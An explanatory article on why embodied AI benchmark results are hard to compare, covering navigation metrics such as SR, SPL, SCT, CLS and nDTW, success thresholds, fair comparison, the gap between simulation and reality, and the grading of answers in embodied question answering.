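# Why embodied AI benchmarks are hard to compare: metrics, datasets, baselines and the case for unified evaluation

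## What must match before two embodied AI results can be compared

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts through a real or simulated body. Examples include a robot arm that has learned to sort cutlery and a program that steers a virtual robot through a scanned apartment. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in such systems, reserves the term for agents that learn and that keep perceiving, deciding and acting in a loop with their surroundings. By this definition, embodied AI overlaps with robotics but excludes robots such as a factory arm that repeats a programmed motion.

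Researchers compare embodied AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for running and scoring them. The usual score is the success rate (SR), the share of attempts that meet the benchmark's success rule. If one paper reports 80% and another 60%, the first system very often can't be assumed to be better, because the two papers used different tasks, places, rules or numbers of attempts. Results from papers about disturbances and attacks are even harder to compare, because researchers also have to choose which disturbances or attacks to apply.

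### One errand, several tasks

A household robot might be asked to find the kitchen, check whether the fridge has any water left, and bring back a bottle. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) introduces its subject with a similar errand. Researchers usually test only parts of such an errand.

A robot that has to find the kitchen may be doing either of two tasks. In object-goal navigation, it receives the name of an object category, such as "fridge", and has to find one without a map in a home it has never seen. Knowing where people usually keep fridges helps. In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), the owner describes a route, such as "leave the bedroom, turn left at the couch and stop at the window". This task depends less on general knowledge about homes and more on matching words to camera images.

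Checking for water is a form of embodied question answering, which can be tested in two ways. The system either receives a recording of someone else's walk through the building or has to explore for itself. *ObsGraph* (2026), a system for exploring and remembering indoor scenes, was tested both ways on the question set OpenEQA. The paper rightly reports the results separately, because an explorer can fail by never reaching the right room. Even a correct answer may not show that the agent looked, since it can often guess from the wording of the question or the label of the room, as *Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) points out.

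Fetching the bottle takes task planning, then manipulation. Task planning breaks the request into steps (go to the fridge, open it, take the bottle, close it, come back), and manipulation is the physical handling. For manipulation, many groups now use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn images and an instruction directly into robot actions.

Most of this testing happens in a simulator, a program that computes what the robot's sensors would register and how the scene changes when the robot acts. One attempt at one task is an episode. *RoboScope Kit* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode as a cycle that begins from a set task and starting state. The simulator renders an observation, the model returns an action and the simulator carries it out, and this repeats until the task succeeds or the steps run out. AI Habitat, a widely used simulation platform, defines an episode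 in its *Concepts and Terminology Reference* as the stored description behind such an attempt, which gives the scene, the robot's starting position and orientation, and the goal. Because the description is a file, two laboratories can run exactly the same episode. Benchmark designers also divide their data into splits for training, validation (tuning) and the final test, so a validation score and a test score on the same benchmark come from different homes.

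### Robustness, security and physical safety

Robustness is how much performance survives a perturbation, meaning a deliberate change to the images, sensor readings, instructions or scene. For example, *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) puts a mirror in the scene and checks whether the robot still completes its tasks. Security is how well a system resists an attacker who is trying to fool it, for example by feeding false signals to the laser sensor it uses to detect obstacles. Physical safety concerns whether the robot causes harm. If a robot brings the bottle but shuts the fridge door on a child's fingers, a rule that checks only where the bottle ended up would count the episode as a success.

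The same event can fall under more than one of these headings. Feng and colleagues note that a laser attack which causes a collision is both a security and a safety incident, and that a chance reflection can produce the same error without an attacker. Papers also use these terms loosely. Wang and colleagues define safety as a model's ability to withstand perturbations, which is called robustness above. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) keeps the two apart and treats robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. So two papers can both report on "safety" but measure different properties. Harm itself often goes uncounted. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) looked for counts of safety events, human interventions and recoveries in the published material on nine groups of methods, and could not identify them for seven.

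### The parts of a reported result

A success rate depends on much more than the system being tested. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls an embodied benchmark a compound artefact, made up of environments, task templates, success conditions, scoring scripts, baselines and more. AI Habitat's *Habitat Navigation Challenge 2023* (2023) is unusually explicit about these parts, so its object-goal contest is a good example.

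| Part of the result | In the 2023 object-goal contest |
|---|---|
| Task | Find any chair, couch, potted plant, bed, toilet or TV, as named, in an unseen home without a map |
| Environment and data | 216 scanned scenes: 145 for training, 36 for validation, 35 for testing |
| System | The agent that each team submits, in a simulated body modelled on the Hello Robot Stretch |
| Success rule | The agent stops within 1.0 m of such an object, at a spot from which it could see the object by turning or tilting its view |
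| Metric | Success, and success weighted by path length (SPL), which discounts detours |
| Perturbation or threat model | None |
| Baseline | No clean baseline needed; teams compare themselves with other entries |
| Settings and number of trials | 1,000 episodes, 48 hours in total, the same type of cloud computer for everyone, a noiseless position sensor |

Studies of robustness or security must report two more things. The first is what the researchers changed or, if they assume an attacker, the threat model, meaning the attacker's access, knowledge, budget and aim. The second is a clean baseline, the same system's score on the same episodes with no perturbation. Without it, a score of 40% in front of a mirror could mean that the mirror greatly reduced the robot's performance or that the robot performed poorly anyway. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* ran each policy (the program that chooses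 the robot's actions) on matched layouts with and without mirrors, and matched the random seeds that fix the chance elements of a run. It used fifteen runs per task in each condition for four of the policies, but only five for a fifth, Astra. Readers comparing how much each policy's score dropped need to know about this difference.

The system is also harder to separate from its benchmark than the table implies. Wu and colleagues compare the inputs and outputs of two manipulation benchmarks. LIBERO supplies two camera images and takes a small change in the position of the robot's hand, plus a gripper command. RoboTwin supplies three images and takes target positions for the joints and grippers of two arms. A model with scores on both needed different connecting code for each, and may also have been trained separately for each.

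### What makes a comparison fair

A comparison is fair when only one part differs. If the question is which system is better, only the system may change; if it is which attack does more damage or which defence helps more, only the attack or the defence may change. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, have a convenient notation. They write *S*(*m*, *c*) for the expected success of model *m* under conditions *c*. A fair comparison of two models is then

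*S*(*m*₁, *c*) − *S*(*m*₂, *c*),

with the same *c* on both sides. Subtract *S*(*m*₂, *c*₂) from *S*(*m*₁, *c*₁) instead, and the answer mixes the models' abilities with the difficulty of the conditions. Nothing in the two published numbers allows a reader to pull them apart again.

Experimenters have practical ways to hold *c* constant. In simulation, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) used the same simulation parameters and starting conditions for every policy. On real robots, the operator saw an image of the intended scene laid over the camera view and moved objects until the two matched. *RoboArena* (2025), a scheme for testing policies at many sites, has evaluators compare two policies in closely matched scenes without knowing which is which.

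It isn't always obvious, though, whether a setting is part of the system being tested or part of the test conditions. VLA models predict several actions at once, and a setting determines how many the robot carries out before it looks again. On one group of LIBERO tasks, Ide and colleagues ran the models X-VLA and π0.5 with the settings their developers distribute (30 and 50 actions) and got 99.0% and 85.7%. With ten actions for both, the scores were 97.8% and 98.2%, so X-VLA's 13-point lead disappeared. The first comparison is useful to someone choosing a package to use as it comes, while someone asking which model is more capable probably wants the second. Either can be fair if the paper states which one it is.

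Even a fair comparison holds only for the conditions it tested. Ide and colleagues then moved the target object by 4 to 12 cm, keeping only positions where a different model succeeded at least 75% of the time, as evidence that the task could be done. With ten actions for both models, X-VLA now succeeded in 22.1% of episodes and π0.5 in 89.5%. The original tie was genuine, but it covered very few object positions.

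### Ranking, measuring and predicting

How closely two evaluations must match depends on what the comparison is for, and ranking systems demands the least. Suppose a dim room lowers two robots' scores by 20 points each. Both scores are then misleading about performance in daylight, but the ranking is unchanged. If a change of conditions shifts the first model's success by δ₁ and the second's by δ₂, the margin between them moves by δ₁ − δ₂, and the ranking reverses only if that movement more than erases the original lead. Ide and colleagues found that most changes of condition altered margins without reversing them, but there were exceptions. A robustness benchmark called LIBERO-Plus adds irrelevant text to most of its instructions, and on one part of it the model π0 led a rival, SmolVLA-LP, by 36.5 points. With the irrelevant text removed, π0 trailed by 12.4 points, because removing the text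 raised SmolVLA-LP's score by almost 52 points and π0's by about 3.

A simulator can be useful for ranking policies even when its success rates are badly wrong, because a ranking only needs the order to be right. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa et al., 2026) rebuilt three real scenes in simulation and compared two policies on three tasks in each. The same policy did better in simulation and on the real robot in eight of nine cases, but the simulated success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. The one mismatch is weak evidence against the simulator's ranking, because the policies scored 40% and 35% in the real trials, a difference of one success with 20 trials each.

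Measuring the size of a difference between two systems requires more than ranking them. An error of 31 points may leave the ranking unchanged but invalidate a claim that some defence restores 15 points of lost performance. All the test conditions must match, and each system's score must stay about the same when the test is repeated. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which describes an online service for testing on real robots, calls this repeatability "stability" and uses "fairness" more narrowly than above, to mean a consistent relative order. It reports that measured success has changed from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, with the same props, task and model. The scores of two models tested side by side may rise and fall together, which preserves their order but leaves neither score reproducible.

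Test conditions also have to resemble the home or warehouse where the robot will work if the results are to predict its behaviour there. Two papers can use identical conditions and still not meet this requirement, since both could use the same unrealistic simulator. The evidence on how well simulated scores carry over to real robots is mixed. *DREAM* (2026) reports simulated success mostly 7 to 14 points below real success, with the policies ranked in the same order. It tested three policies on two tasks, in a simulation reconstructed from the real setup with matching object positions. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) ranked nine models in simulation and on real robots and found rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. The gap between simulation and reality was widest on tasks that need precise alignment or complicated contact, such as inserting tubes. Careful reconstruction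 probably explains some of the difference between the two studies, but they also used different models and tasks, so it is hard to say how much.

Running more simulated episodes won't necessarily make up for a poor match between simulation and reality. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated runs with a few paired real ones to estimate real performance. Where simulated outcomes predicted real ones poorly, adding simulated runs made the estimate no more precise than using the real trials alone.

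### The state of the evidence on attacks and defences

Research on attacks and defences meets these requirements poorly, at least in navigation. Wang and colleagues surveyed this work in August 2025 and criticised its evidence on four grounds. Much of it is qualitative, without rigorous measurement. Studies that do measure tend to use different datasets, or ones built for that particular study. Direct comparisons with other security methods are lacking. Different tasks also use different metrics, so results in visual exploration and question answering cannot be compared on the same scale.

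The middle two complaints are the most serious for anybody choosing a defence. If every team tests its own method on its own data, the environment and the method change together, so the results can't be compared fairly. The complaint about metrics is only partly fair, because some variety is unavoidable. A path-length score, for example, is meaningless for a system that answers questions from a recording. The problem is the use of different metrics for the same task, which has no such justification.

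Wang and colleagues don't count how many studies have each fault, so their diagnosis is an expert judgement. Their catalogue of eight evaluation datasets does support their point about data. It gives the size of one dataset as 2,688 images, another as 150 scenes, a third as 312 object categories and a fourth as 308 tasks, and these units can't be converted into one another. In *SoK*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 96 papers on robot security and privacy and likewise found no shared benchmark or standard metrics.

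The survey also sorts evaluation by who or what does the scoring. In human-based evaluation, people judge the outcome. One of the eight datasets uses human ratings and eye-tracking to assess how natural physical attacks on driving images look. Formula-based evaluation, used by six of the datasets, computes a score from recorded facts, such as whether the robot stopped near the target and how far it travelled. Model-based evaluation uses a language model as the judge. The remaining dataset uses GPT-4 to assess plans for household tasks, because an abstract request can have many acceptable plans and a formula based on only one of them would mark the others wrong.

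What must match depends on the kind of scoring. Wang and colleagues describe human judgement as accurate and reliable, but two panels can apply different standards. Formulas give repeatable scores only if both papers use the same thresholds. Wang and colleagues also recommend wider use of model judges to save labour, but identical plans can receive different scores if two papers use different models or different instructions. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) therefore calls for documented criteria and consistency checks wherever people or models do the scoring.

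## Success and path metrics in navigation

Navigation researchers noticed early that they couldn't compare their results, and a working group formed in response. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) sets out its recommendations. Two years of rapid work had produced task definitions and test rules that were sometimes incompatible. The group hoped that agreeing on both would speed up progress, as it had in computer vision.

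Some of the incompatibility came from the task itself. The goal could be a set of coordinates, an object of some category or a type of room. Some teams tested agents in buildings they had never entered, while others first trained them for days or weeks in the same building. The group asked researchers to state what the agent can sense and how much of the building it has already seen, but didn't require a single setup.

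The group was firmer about scoring. In some papers an episode ended in success as soon as the agent came close enough to the goal, so an agent looking for a fridge could succeed by passing it without recognising it. The group recommended that agents use a "done" action to signal that they have finished. An agent succeeds only if it is close enough to the goal when it gives the signal, and fails if it never gives it. The group also wanted papers to measure closeness along the shortest walkable path, because a robot on the wrong side of a wall can be 1 m from the goal in a straight line but far from it on foot. Finally, it recommended success weighted by path length (SPL) as the single main score.

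### Success, distance and detours

The simplest score is the success rate. If there are *N* episodes, and *S*ᵢ is 1 when episode *i* succeeds and 0 when it fails, then

SR = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ.

An episode normally succeeds if the agent stops within a threshold distance *τ* of the goal. The success rate does not measure the path taken, and it counts all failures equally. With a 3 m threshold, stopping 3.1 m from the goal counts the same as stopping 30 m away.

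Navigation error (NE) does register the size of a miss. It is the average distance *d*ᵢ between the agent's final position and the goal, over successes and failures together:

NE = (1/*N*) Σ *d*ᵢ.

A single large miss can dominate the average navigation error. An agent that stops 1 m from the goal nine times and 41 m away once has an average error of 5 m and a success rate of 90% at a 3 m threshold. An agent that always stops 4 m away has a lower average error, 4 m, but a success rate of 0%.

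The oracle success rate (OSR) is the share of episodes in which the agent came within the threshold at any point on its path:

OSR = (1/*N*) Σ 1[minₜ *d*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *τ*],

where *d*ᵢ(*t*) is the distance to the goal at time *t*, and the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the generous rule that the working group rejected as a test of success, but it is useful for diagnosis. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, read a large gap between OSR and SR as a sign that an agent has trouble knowing when to stop. On its own, OSR favours wandering, since an agent that tours the whole building will pass the goal sooner or later.

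SPL discounts each success for any detour. If ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal and *p*ᵢ the length of the path the agent took, then

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, ℓᵢ).

A failure contributes 0, a success by the shortest path contributes 1, and a success by a path twice as long contributes 0.5. Many papers multiply the result by 100. The denominator uses a maximum because an agent may stop just inside the threshold and so walk less than ℓᵢ, which could otherwise give it a score above 1. The maximum also lets an agent take some detours without losing score when the threshold is loose. On a 10 m route with a 3 m threshold, an agent needs to walk only 7 m, so it can walk an extra 3 m and still score 1.

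Suppose two agents attempt the same ten episodes, each with a shortest path of 10 m. Agent A succeeds in eight but walks 20 m each time. Agent B succeeds in six but always takes the shortest path.

| | Successes | Path length in successes | SR | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 of 10 | 20 m | 0.8 | 8 × (10/20) / 10 = 0.4 |
| Agent B | 6 of 10 | 10 m | 0.6 | 6 × (10/10) / 10 = 0.6 |

A has the higher success rate and B the higher SPL. If one paper reported only A's success rate and another only B's SPL, both figures would be at least 0.6, and readers couldn't tell which agent to prefer. Even with all four numbers, the choice depends on the job. If someone has to fetch the robot after every failure, A is probably better despite its longer paths. SPL weights failures against detours in a fixed way, and under that weighting A scores below B once A's paths exceed 13.3 m.

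Such reversals occur in published results too. *VLNVerse* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a VLN benchmark set in 263 simulated homes, tested two agents built on the same language model. One kept a written summary of its travels, and the other kept a map in text form. When the agents also received a picture of the target, the map agent succeeded in 42.6% of episodes and the summary agent in 29.3%. But the map agent had a lower SPL, 5.2 against 7.8 (out of 100), because it travelled 54.5 m per episode on average, compared with 24.4 m for the summary agent.

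SPL equals the success rate multiplied by the average efficiency of the successful episodes, where efficiency is ℓᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, ℓᵢ). Dividing SPL by the success rate therefore recovers the average efficiency, but the result needs careful interpretation. In the step-by-step instruction task of Lin and colleagues, Seq2Seq, an old and simple model, had a success rate of 30.2% and an SPL of 28.2, so its successful paths were about 93% efficient. People succeeded 86.0% of the time with an SPL of 68.6, so their successful paths were only about 80% efficient. Seq2Seq's efficiency was probably higher because it succeeded mainly on short, direct routes, while people also completed the harder ones and wandered a little on the way.

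The human result also helps in interpreting SPL. Anderson and colleagues called the measure stringent, expected 0.5 to be a good score in unfamiliar and fairly complex buildings, and suggested using human scores to calibrate it on each dataset. Without such a reference, an SPL of 0.5 on one dataset is hard to compare with the same score on another.

### Time and the robot's body

Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, objected that SPL ignores a robot's dynamics, meaning how its body can move. SPL measures distance rather than time, so pausing or turning on the spot doesn't lower the score, and hugging a corner scores higher than taking a wider curve even where the curve is quicker. They trained agents with the same top speeds but different ways of moving. Some had to stop before turning, while others could drive and turn at the same time, as many real wheeled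 robots can.

In simulation, the stop-and-turn agent and the better of the curving agents had nearly the same SPL over 497 test episodes, at 87.9 and 88.1. The curving agent succeeded more often (98.8% against 94.0%) but took longer paths, and these differences cancelled out. To remove the effect of success rate, Yokoyama and colleagues recalculated SPL on the 87% of episodes that all six of their trained agents had completed. On those episodes, the stop-and-turn agent scored higher, with 94.9 against 91.6. This is a sensible remedy for the Seq2Seq problem above, although it requires results for every episode and leaves out the hardest ones.

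Their own metric, success weighted by completion time (SCT), replaces lengths with times:

SCT = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ · *T*ᵢ / max(*C*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ),

where *C*ᵢ is the time the agent took and *T*ᵢ the shortest time in which a robot with the given dynamics could have reached the goal. On the shared episodes the curving agent now led by 93.7 to 71.8. A real robot in an apartment gave a similar picture. The curving agent took 48 seconds on average and the stop-and-turn agent 74, over paths of about 7 m. SPL put the curving agent slightly behind (89 to 91) and SCT put it well ahead (57 to 37). The real test was small, with two routes and three runs per agent on each, and the SPL gap is well within the variation between runs. The difference in time is much harder to dismiss.

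Computing SCT requires an estimate of *T*ᵢ, which takes a planning algorithm and a model of the robot. The score also depends on whose best time is used. Yokoyama and colleagues scored both agents against the best time of the curving robot. The stop-and-turn agent would have had a higher SCT if they had scored it against the best time its own body allows. Either choice makes sense, because a common standard shows which robot arrives sooner, while an individual standard shows how well each robot uses its body. However, SCT scores from papers that made different choices are not comparable.

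Success weighted by episode length is a cheaper way to penalise dithering, because it counts steps:

SEL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ / max(*e*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the number of steps the agent took and *w*ᵢ the fewest steps that would have sufficed. Unlike SPL, it charges for turning on the spot and for pauses, but it ignores how long each step lasts. It also depends on the list of allowed actions. A right-angle turn takes nine steps for an agent that turns 10° at a time and three for one that turns 30°, so *w*ᵢ has to come from the same list of actions as *e*ᵢ.

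### Following the described route

In VLN the instruction describes a route, but none of the scores so far measures whether the agent followed it. Suppose the start and goal are 8 m apart along a corridor, and the owner, who has just mopped it, tells the robot to take a 20 m route through the kitchen (6 m up, 8 m across and 6 m back down). An obedient agent takes the kitchen route, while a shortcut agent goes straight down the corridor and stops at the goal.

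Suppose one agent follows its instructions along a path of length 20, while another takes the shortest path, of length 8. Both succeed with no navigation error. SPL compares each path with the shortest one, so it penalises the first agent for following the instructions, giving it 8/20 = 0.4 and the shortcut agent a perfect 1.

Whether a benchmark reveals that an agent is ignoring its instructions depends on the benchmark's routes. In Room-to-Room (R2R), the original vision-and-language navigation dataset, the described route is normally the shortest one, so an agent that just heads for the goal appears to follow the instructions. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2020) report in *BabyWalk* that Jain and colleagues (2019) found that agents trained on R2R reached the goal at high rates without following the instructions. In response, Jain and colleagues introduced Room-for-Room (R4R), a dataset that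 joins R2R routes into longer, more winding ones, and a metric that compares the agent's path with the described route.

That metric is coverage weighted by length score (CLS), the product of two parts:

CLS = PC × LS.

Path coverage (PC) measures how close the agent came to each point of the described route. Write *R* for the described route, |*R*| for its number of points and *d*(*r*, *P*) for the distance from a point *r* on the route to the nearest point of the agent's path *P*. Then

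PC = (1/|*R*|) Σ exp(−*d*(*r*, *P*)/*τ*),

with the sum running over all the points *r*. A point that the agent passed through contributes 1, and a point far from its path contributes almost nothing. The length score (LS) compares the length *L* of the agent's path with an expected length *E*, which is PC times the length of the described route:

LS = *E* / (*E* + |*E* − *L*|).

This part catches an agent that covers the route by roaming everywhere.

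CLS ignores the order in which the agent visits the points. If the instruction is to walk clockwise around the kitchen table and return to the start, an agent that walks the same loop anticlockwise gets full marks. (An agent that never moves gets a success rate of 1.) Normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW) does take order into account. It pairs the points of the two paths from start to finish, without going backwards and leaving no point unpaired, in whichever way makes the total distance between partners smallest. Calling that smallest total DTW,

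nDTW = exp(−DTW / (|*R*| · *τ*)).

A perfect match gives 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the paths diverge. A benchmark's nDTW is the average over its episodes. SDTW, its success-weighted version, gives failed episodes nothing:

SDTW = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ · nDTWᵢ.

The next table adds an agent that follows the kitchen route but stops 4 m early. The table assumes a 3 m threshold, straight-line distances and points every 2 m along each path.

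| Agent | SR | NE | SPL | CLS | nDTW | SDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 1 | 0 m | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 0 m | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Early stopper | 0 | 4 m | 0 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0 |

CLS and nDTW barely penalize the early stopper for failing, while SR and SPL give it no credit for the 16 m it walked correctly. SDTW ranks the obedient agent first, but it gives the early stopper the same score as an agent that walked off in the wrong direction. *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (2021) lists desirable properties of a route metric, including that a path that strays a little from the route should score higher than one that cuts it short. The original paper on nDTW and SDTW, *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (2019), reports that human judges preferred nDTW to other metrics. That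 supports using nDTW to judge how well a robot followed its instructions, though perhaps not to judge whether it was useful.

Published rankings also depend on the choice of metric. *P3Nav* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists results on RxR-CE, a VLN benchmark in which agents move freely instead of between fixed points. The system Reborn scored higher than ETPNav on nDTW (63.4 to 61.9), but ETPNav had a higher success rate (54.8% to 48.6%) and a higher SDTW (45.3 to 41.8). Reborn's paths were on average slightly closer to the described routes, but more of them ended in the wrong place.

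### Tasks with more than one condition

Some errands require more than arriving. Goal-condition success gives partial credit for them:

GC = conditions met / conditions required.

A robot told to put a washed cup on a table might put a dirty one there, meeting one of two conditions. Scoring the share of conditions met captures partial progress that a pass-or-fail score misses, but it ignores the path and weights every condition equally. The result also depends on how the scores are averaged. Suppose an agent meets the only condition of one task and one of the four conditions of another. Averaging the two tasks gives (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.63, whereas pooling the conditions gives 2/5 = 0.40.

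In the REVERIE benchmark, the agent has to find an object in a distant room. An episode counts towards remote grounding success (RGS) only if the agent stops close enough and picks out the right object. On the test homes, Li and colleagues report 60.1% navigation success for P3Nav but only 39.8% RGS. P3Nav therefore chose the wrong object in about a third of the episodes in which it navigated successfully.

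When an episode has several goals in a row, a paper also has to state what each success rate is a percentage of. Lin and colleagues define the rate for a later goal as conditional on reaching all the earlier ones. They report 77.1% for the first goal and 46.3% for the second for the agent with the text map, so it reached both goals in about 36% of episodes (0.771 × 0.463). A reader who took 46.3% as a share of all episodes would think it reached both in about 46%.

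### One name, several rules

A metric with the same name and formula can measure different things in two papers, most obviously because their success thresholds can differ.

| Distance allowed | Further condition | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | None | Reaching coordinates, in Yokoyama and colleagues |
| 0.4 m | None | Reaching coordinates, the default in Anderson and colleagues |
| 1 m | The object is in the camera's view | Finding objects in the AI2-THOR simulator, in Anderson and colleagues |
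| 1.0 m | The agent could see the object by turning or tilting its view | Finding objects, in the 2023 Habitat challenge |
| 3 m | None | Most VLN papers |

On an open floor, a 3 m radius covers about 28 m², while a 0.4 m radius covers half a square metre. Rooms in one of the datasets used by Anderson and colleagues average 42 m², so under the VLN rule an agent could stop almost anywhere in the middle of such a room and succeed. That may be reasonable for an instruction like "go to the kitchen" but not for "stop at the sink".

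Changing the success threshold can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent stops 0.3 m from the goal in five episodes out of ten and gets lost in the rest, while another stops 2 m away in nine out of ten. With a 0.4 m threshold, the first agent succeeds in 50% of episodes and the second in none. With a 3 m threshold, their success rates are 50% and 90%. Anderson and colleagues suggested reporting SPL over a range of thresholds, which would reveal such reversals.

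Even the two 1 m rules differ. An agent that stops beside a chair but faces away from it fails under the AI2-THOR rule and succeeds under the Habitat rule. Thresholds based on the robot's size also differ. The working group set its threshold at twice the robot's width, which came to 0.4 m for a robot 0.2 m wide. Yokoyama and colleagues used their robot's radius, 0.2 m, where the working group's rule would have allowed 0.8 m.

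Papers define navigation error in two ways. *Cross-Lingual Vision-Language Navigation* (2019) and *NavHint* (2024) use the length of the shortest walkable path between the final position and the goal. Wang, Sheng and colleagues define it as the straight-line distance, which they also use in their formula for success rate. If an agent stops 1 m from the goal but behind a wall, with a 9 m walk remaining, the first definition gives an error of 9 m and counts the attempt as a failure, while the second gives an error of 1 m and counts it as a success. *Masked Path Modeling for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023) says only "the average distance", which could mean either. A paper's formula may also be less precise than its code, and researchers who share an evaluation script will get consistent numbers whatever their papers say, but readers can't check this from the papers alone.

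An episode usually counts towards the oracle success rate (OSR) if any point on the agent's path is close enough to the goal. The survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Gu, Stefani and colleagues, 2022) gives this rule. In *VLNVerse*, Lin and colleagues instead define OSR by the walking distance from the agent's final position to the goal. Their success rate (SR) already requires a stop within the threshold, so under this definition OSR could exceed SR mainly through episodes that ended near the goal without a stop command. Yet one of their agents has an OSR of 69.7% and an SR of 51.6%, and the agent with the text map has 77.1% and 42.6% when it receives a picture of the target. Gaps that large fit the usual rule much better, so the code probably follows that rule and the written definition is wrong, but only checking the code could confirm this.

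The definition of success can also depend on collisions. SR and SPL normally ignore them, so a robot that scrapes along every wall loses points only if its path gets longer. Lin and colleagues report a separate collision rate, the number of collisions per action. They also compared a lenient rule, under which agents jump between points and bypass obstacles on the way, with a strict rule that fails the episode if an obstacle pushes the agent by 0.1 m. The agent with the text map succeeded in 25.5% of episodes under the lenient rule and 16.7% under the strict one.

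The shortest path in SPL depends on the robot as well as the building. Anderson and colleagues note that a drone can fly over furniture that a wheeled robot has to go around, so the two have different values of ℓᵢ for the same start and goal. A wide robot may also need a longer route than a narrow one. SPL is therefore better suited to comparing programs on the same robot than to comparing different robots.

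nDTW is the most delicate of these scores, because it depends on the threshold and on how densely each path is recorded. With a 1 m threshold in place of 3 m, the shortcut agent's score drops from 0.28 to 0.02. If somebody takes |*R*| to mean the length of the route in metres instead of its number of points, the same score rises to 0.50. And suppose the obedient agent's position log has an entry every 0.25 m, while the described route still has a point every 2 m. Every extra entry needs a partner on the route, and most entries lie some way from the nearest one. The agent's score falls from 1.00 to 0.30, about the same as the shortcut agent's, although it walked the route perfectly. Two papers can compare nDTW scores only if they space the points in the same way.

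### The metrics that recent VLN papers put first

The working group recommended SPL as the main measure of navigation, but VLN papers haven't followed that advice consistently. *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation by Generating Future-View Image Semantics* (2023) reports seven metrics and treats success rate (SR) as the main one. More recent papers tend to report both. Li and colleagues name SR and SPL as their primary metrics on every dataset they use, Lin and colleagues give both for every split in their main comparison of trained models, and Wang, Sheng and colleagues use both to chart the field's progress. These papers are too few to establish general practice, but they suggest that reporting both is a working convention for 2025 and 2026.

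Reporting success rate and SPL together is much better than reporting either alone, since readers can then separate failures from detours. But neither score measures whether a system followed the described route, which is a strange omission for a task about following instructions. Li and colleagues add nDTW and SDTW on RxR-CE, but on R2R-CE, the free-movement version of R2R, they add navigation error and oracle success instead. The lack of a route metric matters less on R2R-CE than it would elsewhere, because the described routes are mostly the shortest ones and SPL partly stands in for one. Still, readers can't use those tables to tell whether a system follows directions equally well on both benchmarks.

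Reporting both success rate and SPL can also complicate a claim that one system is best. On REVERIE's validation homes, P3Nav and the earlier system VER had the same success rate, 55.98%. VER had a higher SPL (39.7 against 36.8), so its successful paths were about 71% efficient and P3Nav's about 66%. On the test homes, P3Nav scored higher on both.

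## Scores for answering questions, planning tasks and handling objects

A script can compute all the navigation scores above from the robot's recorded positions. Answers and plans are harder to score, because a correct one can be worded in many ways and someone has to decide which wordings count. Manipulation benchmarks differ in how much credit they give for a partly finished task, although the final result, such as whether a cup is on the shelf, seems easier to check.

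### Grading an answer

Early work on embodied question answering avoided the problem of wording by fixing the possible answers. The dataset EQA v1, which *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) uses, has 191 candidate answers, and a system's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. Multiple-choice tests work the same way. The survey *Vision-Language Navigation* (2021) lists another measure for embodied question answering, the average rank of the correct answer in the system's ranking of candidates, where lower is better.

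Exact matching works badly once systems answer in their own words. *An Embodied Generalist Agent in 3D World* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen chair whose reference colour is "dark brown". A strict exact match rejects "brown", which most people would accept. Measuring how far the two texts overlap is more lenient but can be just as misleading. *Memory-Centric Embodied Question Answering* (2025) reports one such measure, ROUGE-L, alongside a grade from GPT-4o:

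ROUGE-L = 2 · LCS / (|*R*| + |*C*|),

where |*R*| and |*C*| are the numbers of words in the reference and the answer, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. Suppose the reference is "the door is open". The wrong answer "the door is closed" scores 2 × 3 / 8 = 0.75, while the right answer "open" scores only 2 × 1 / 5 = 0.4.

Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues (2024), in *OpenEQA*, used a model judge instead. Their benchmark has 1,636 questions about real buildings, and a language model compares each answer with a human one and gives it a rating *σ*ᵢ from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right). The overall score is

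*C* = (1/*N*) Σ (*σ*ᵢ − 1)/4 × 100%.

A score of 60% on this scale can come from a system that got 60% of the answers right and the rest wrong, or from one that never got a 5 but had a mixture of 3s and 4s. Other papers convert the ratings differently. On another question set, *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) divides the rating by 5, so a rating of 3 earns 60% instead of 50%, and a system that gets everything wrong still scores 20%.

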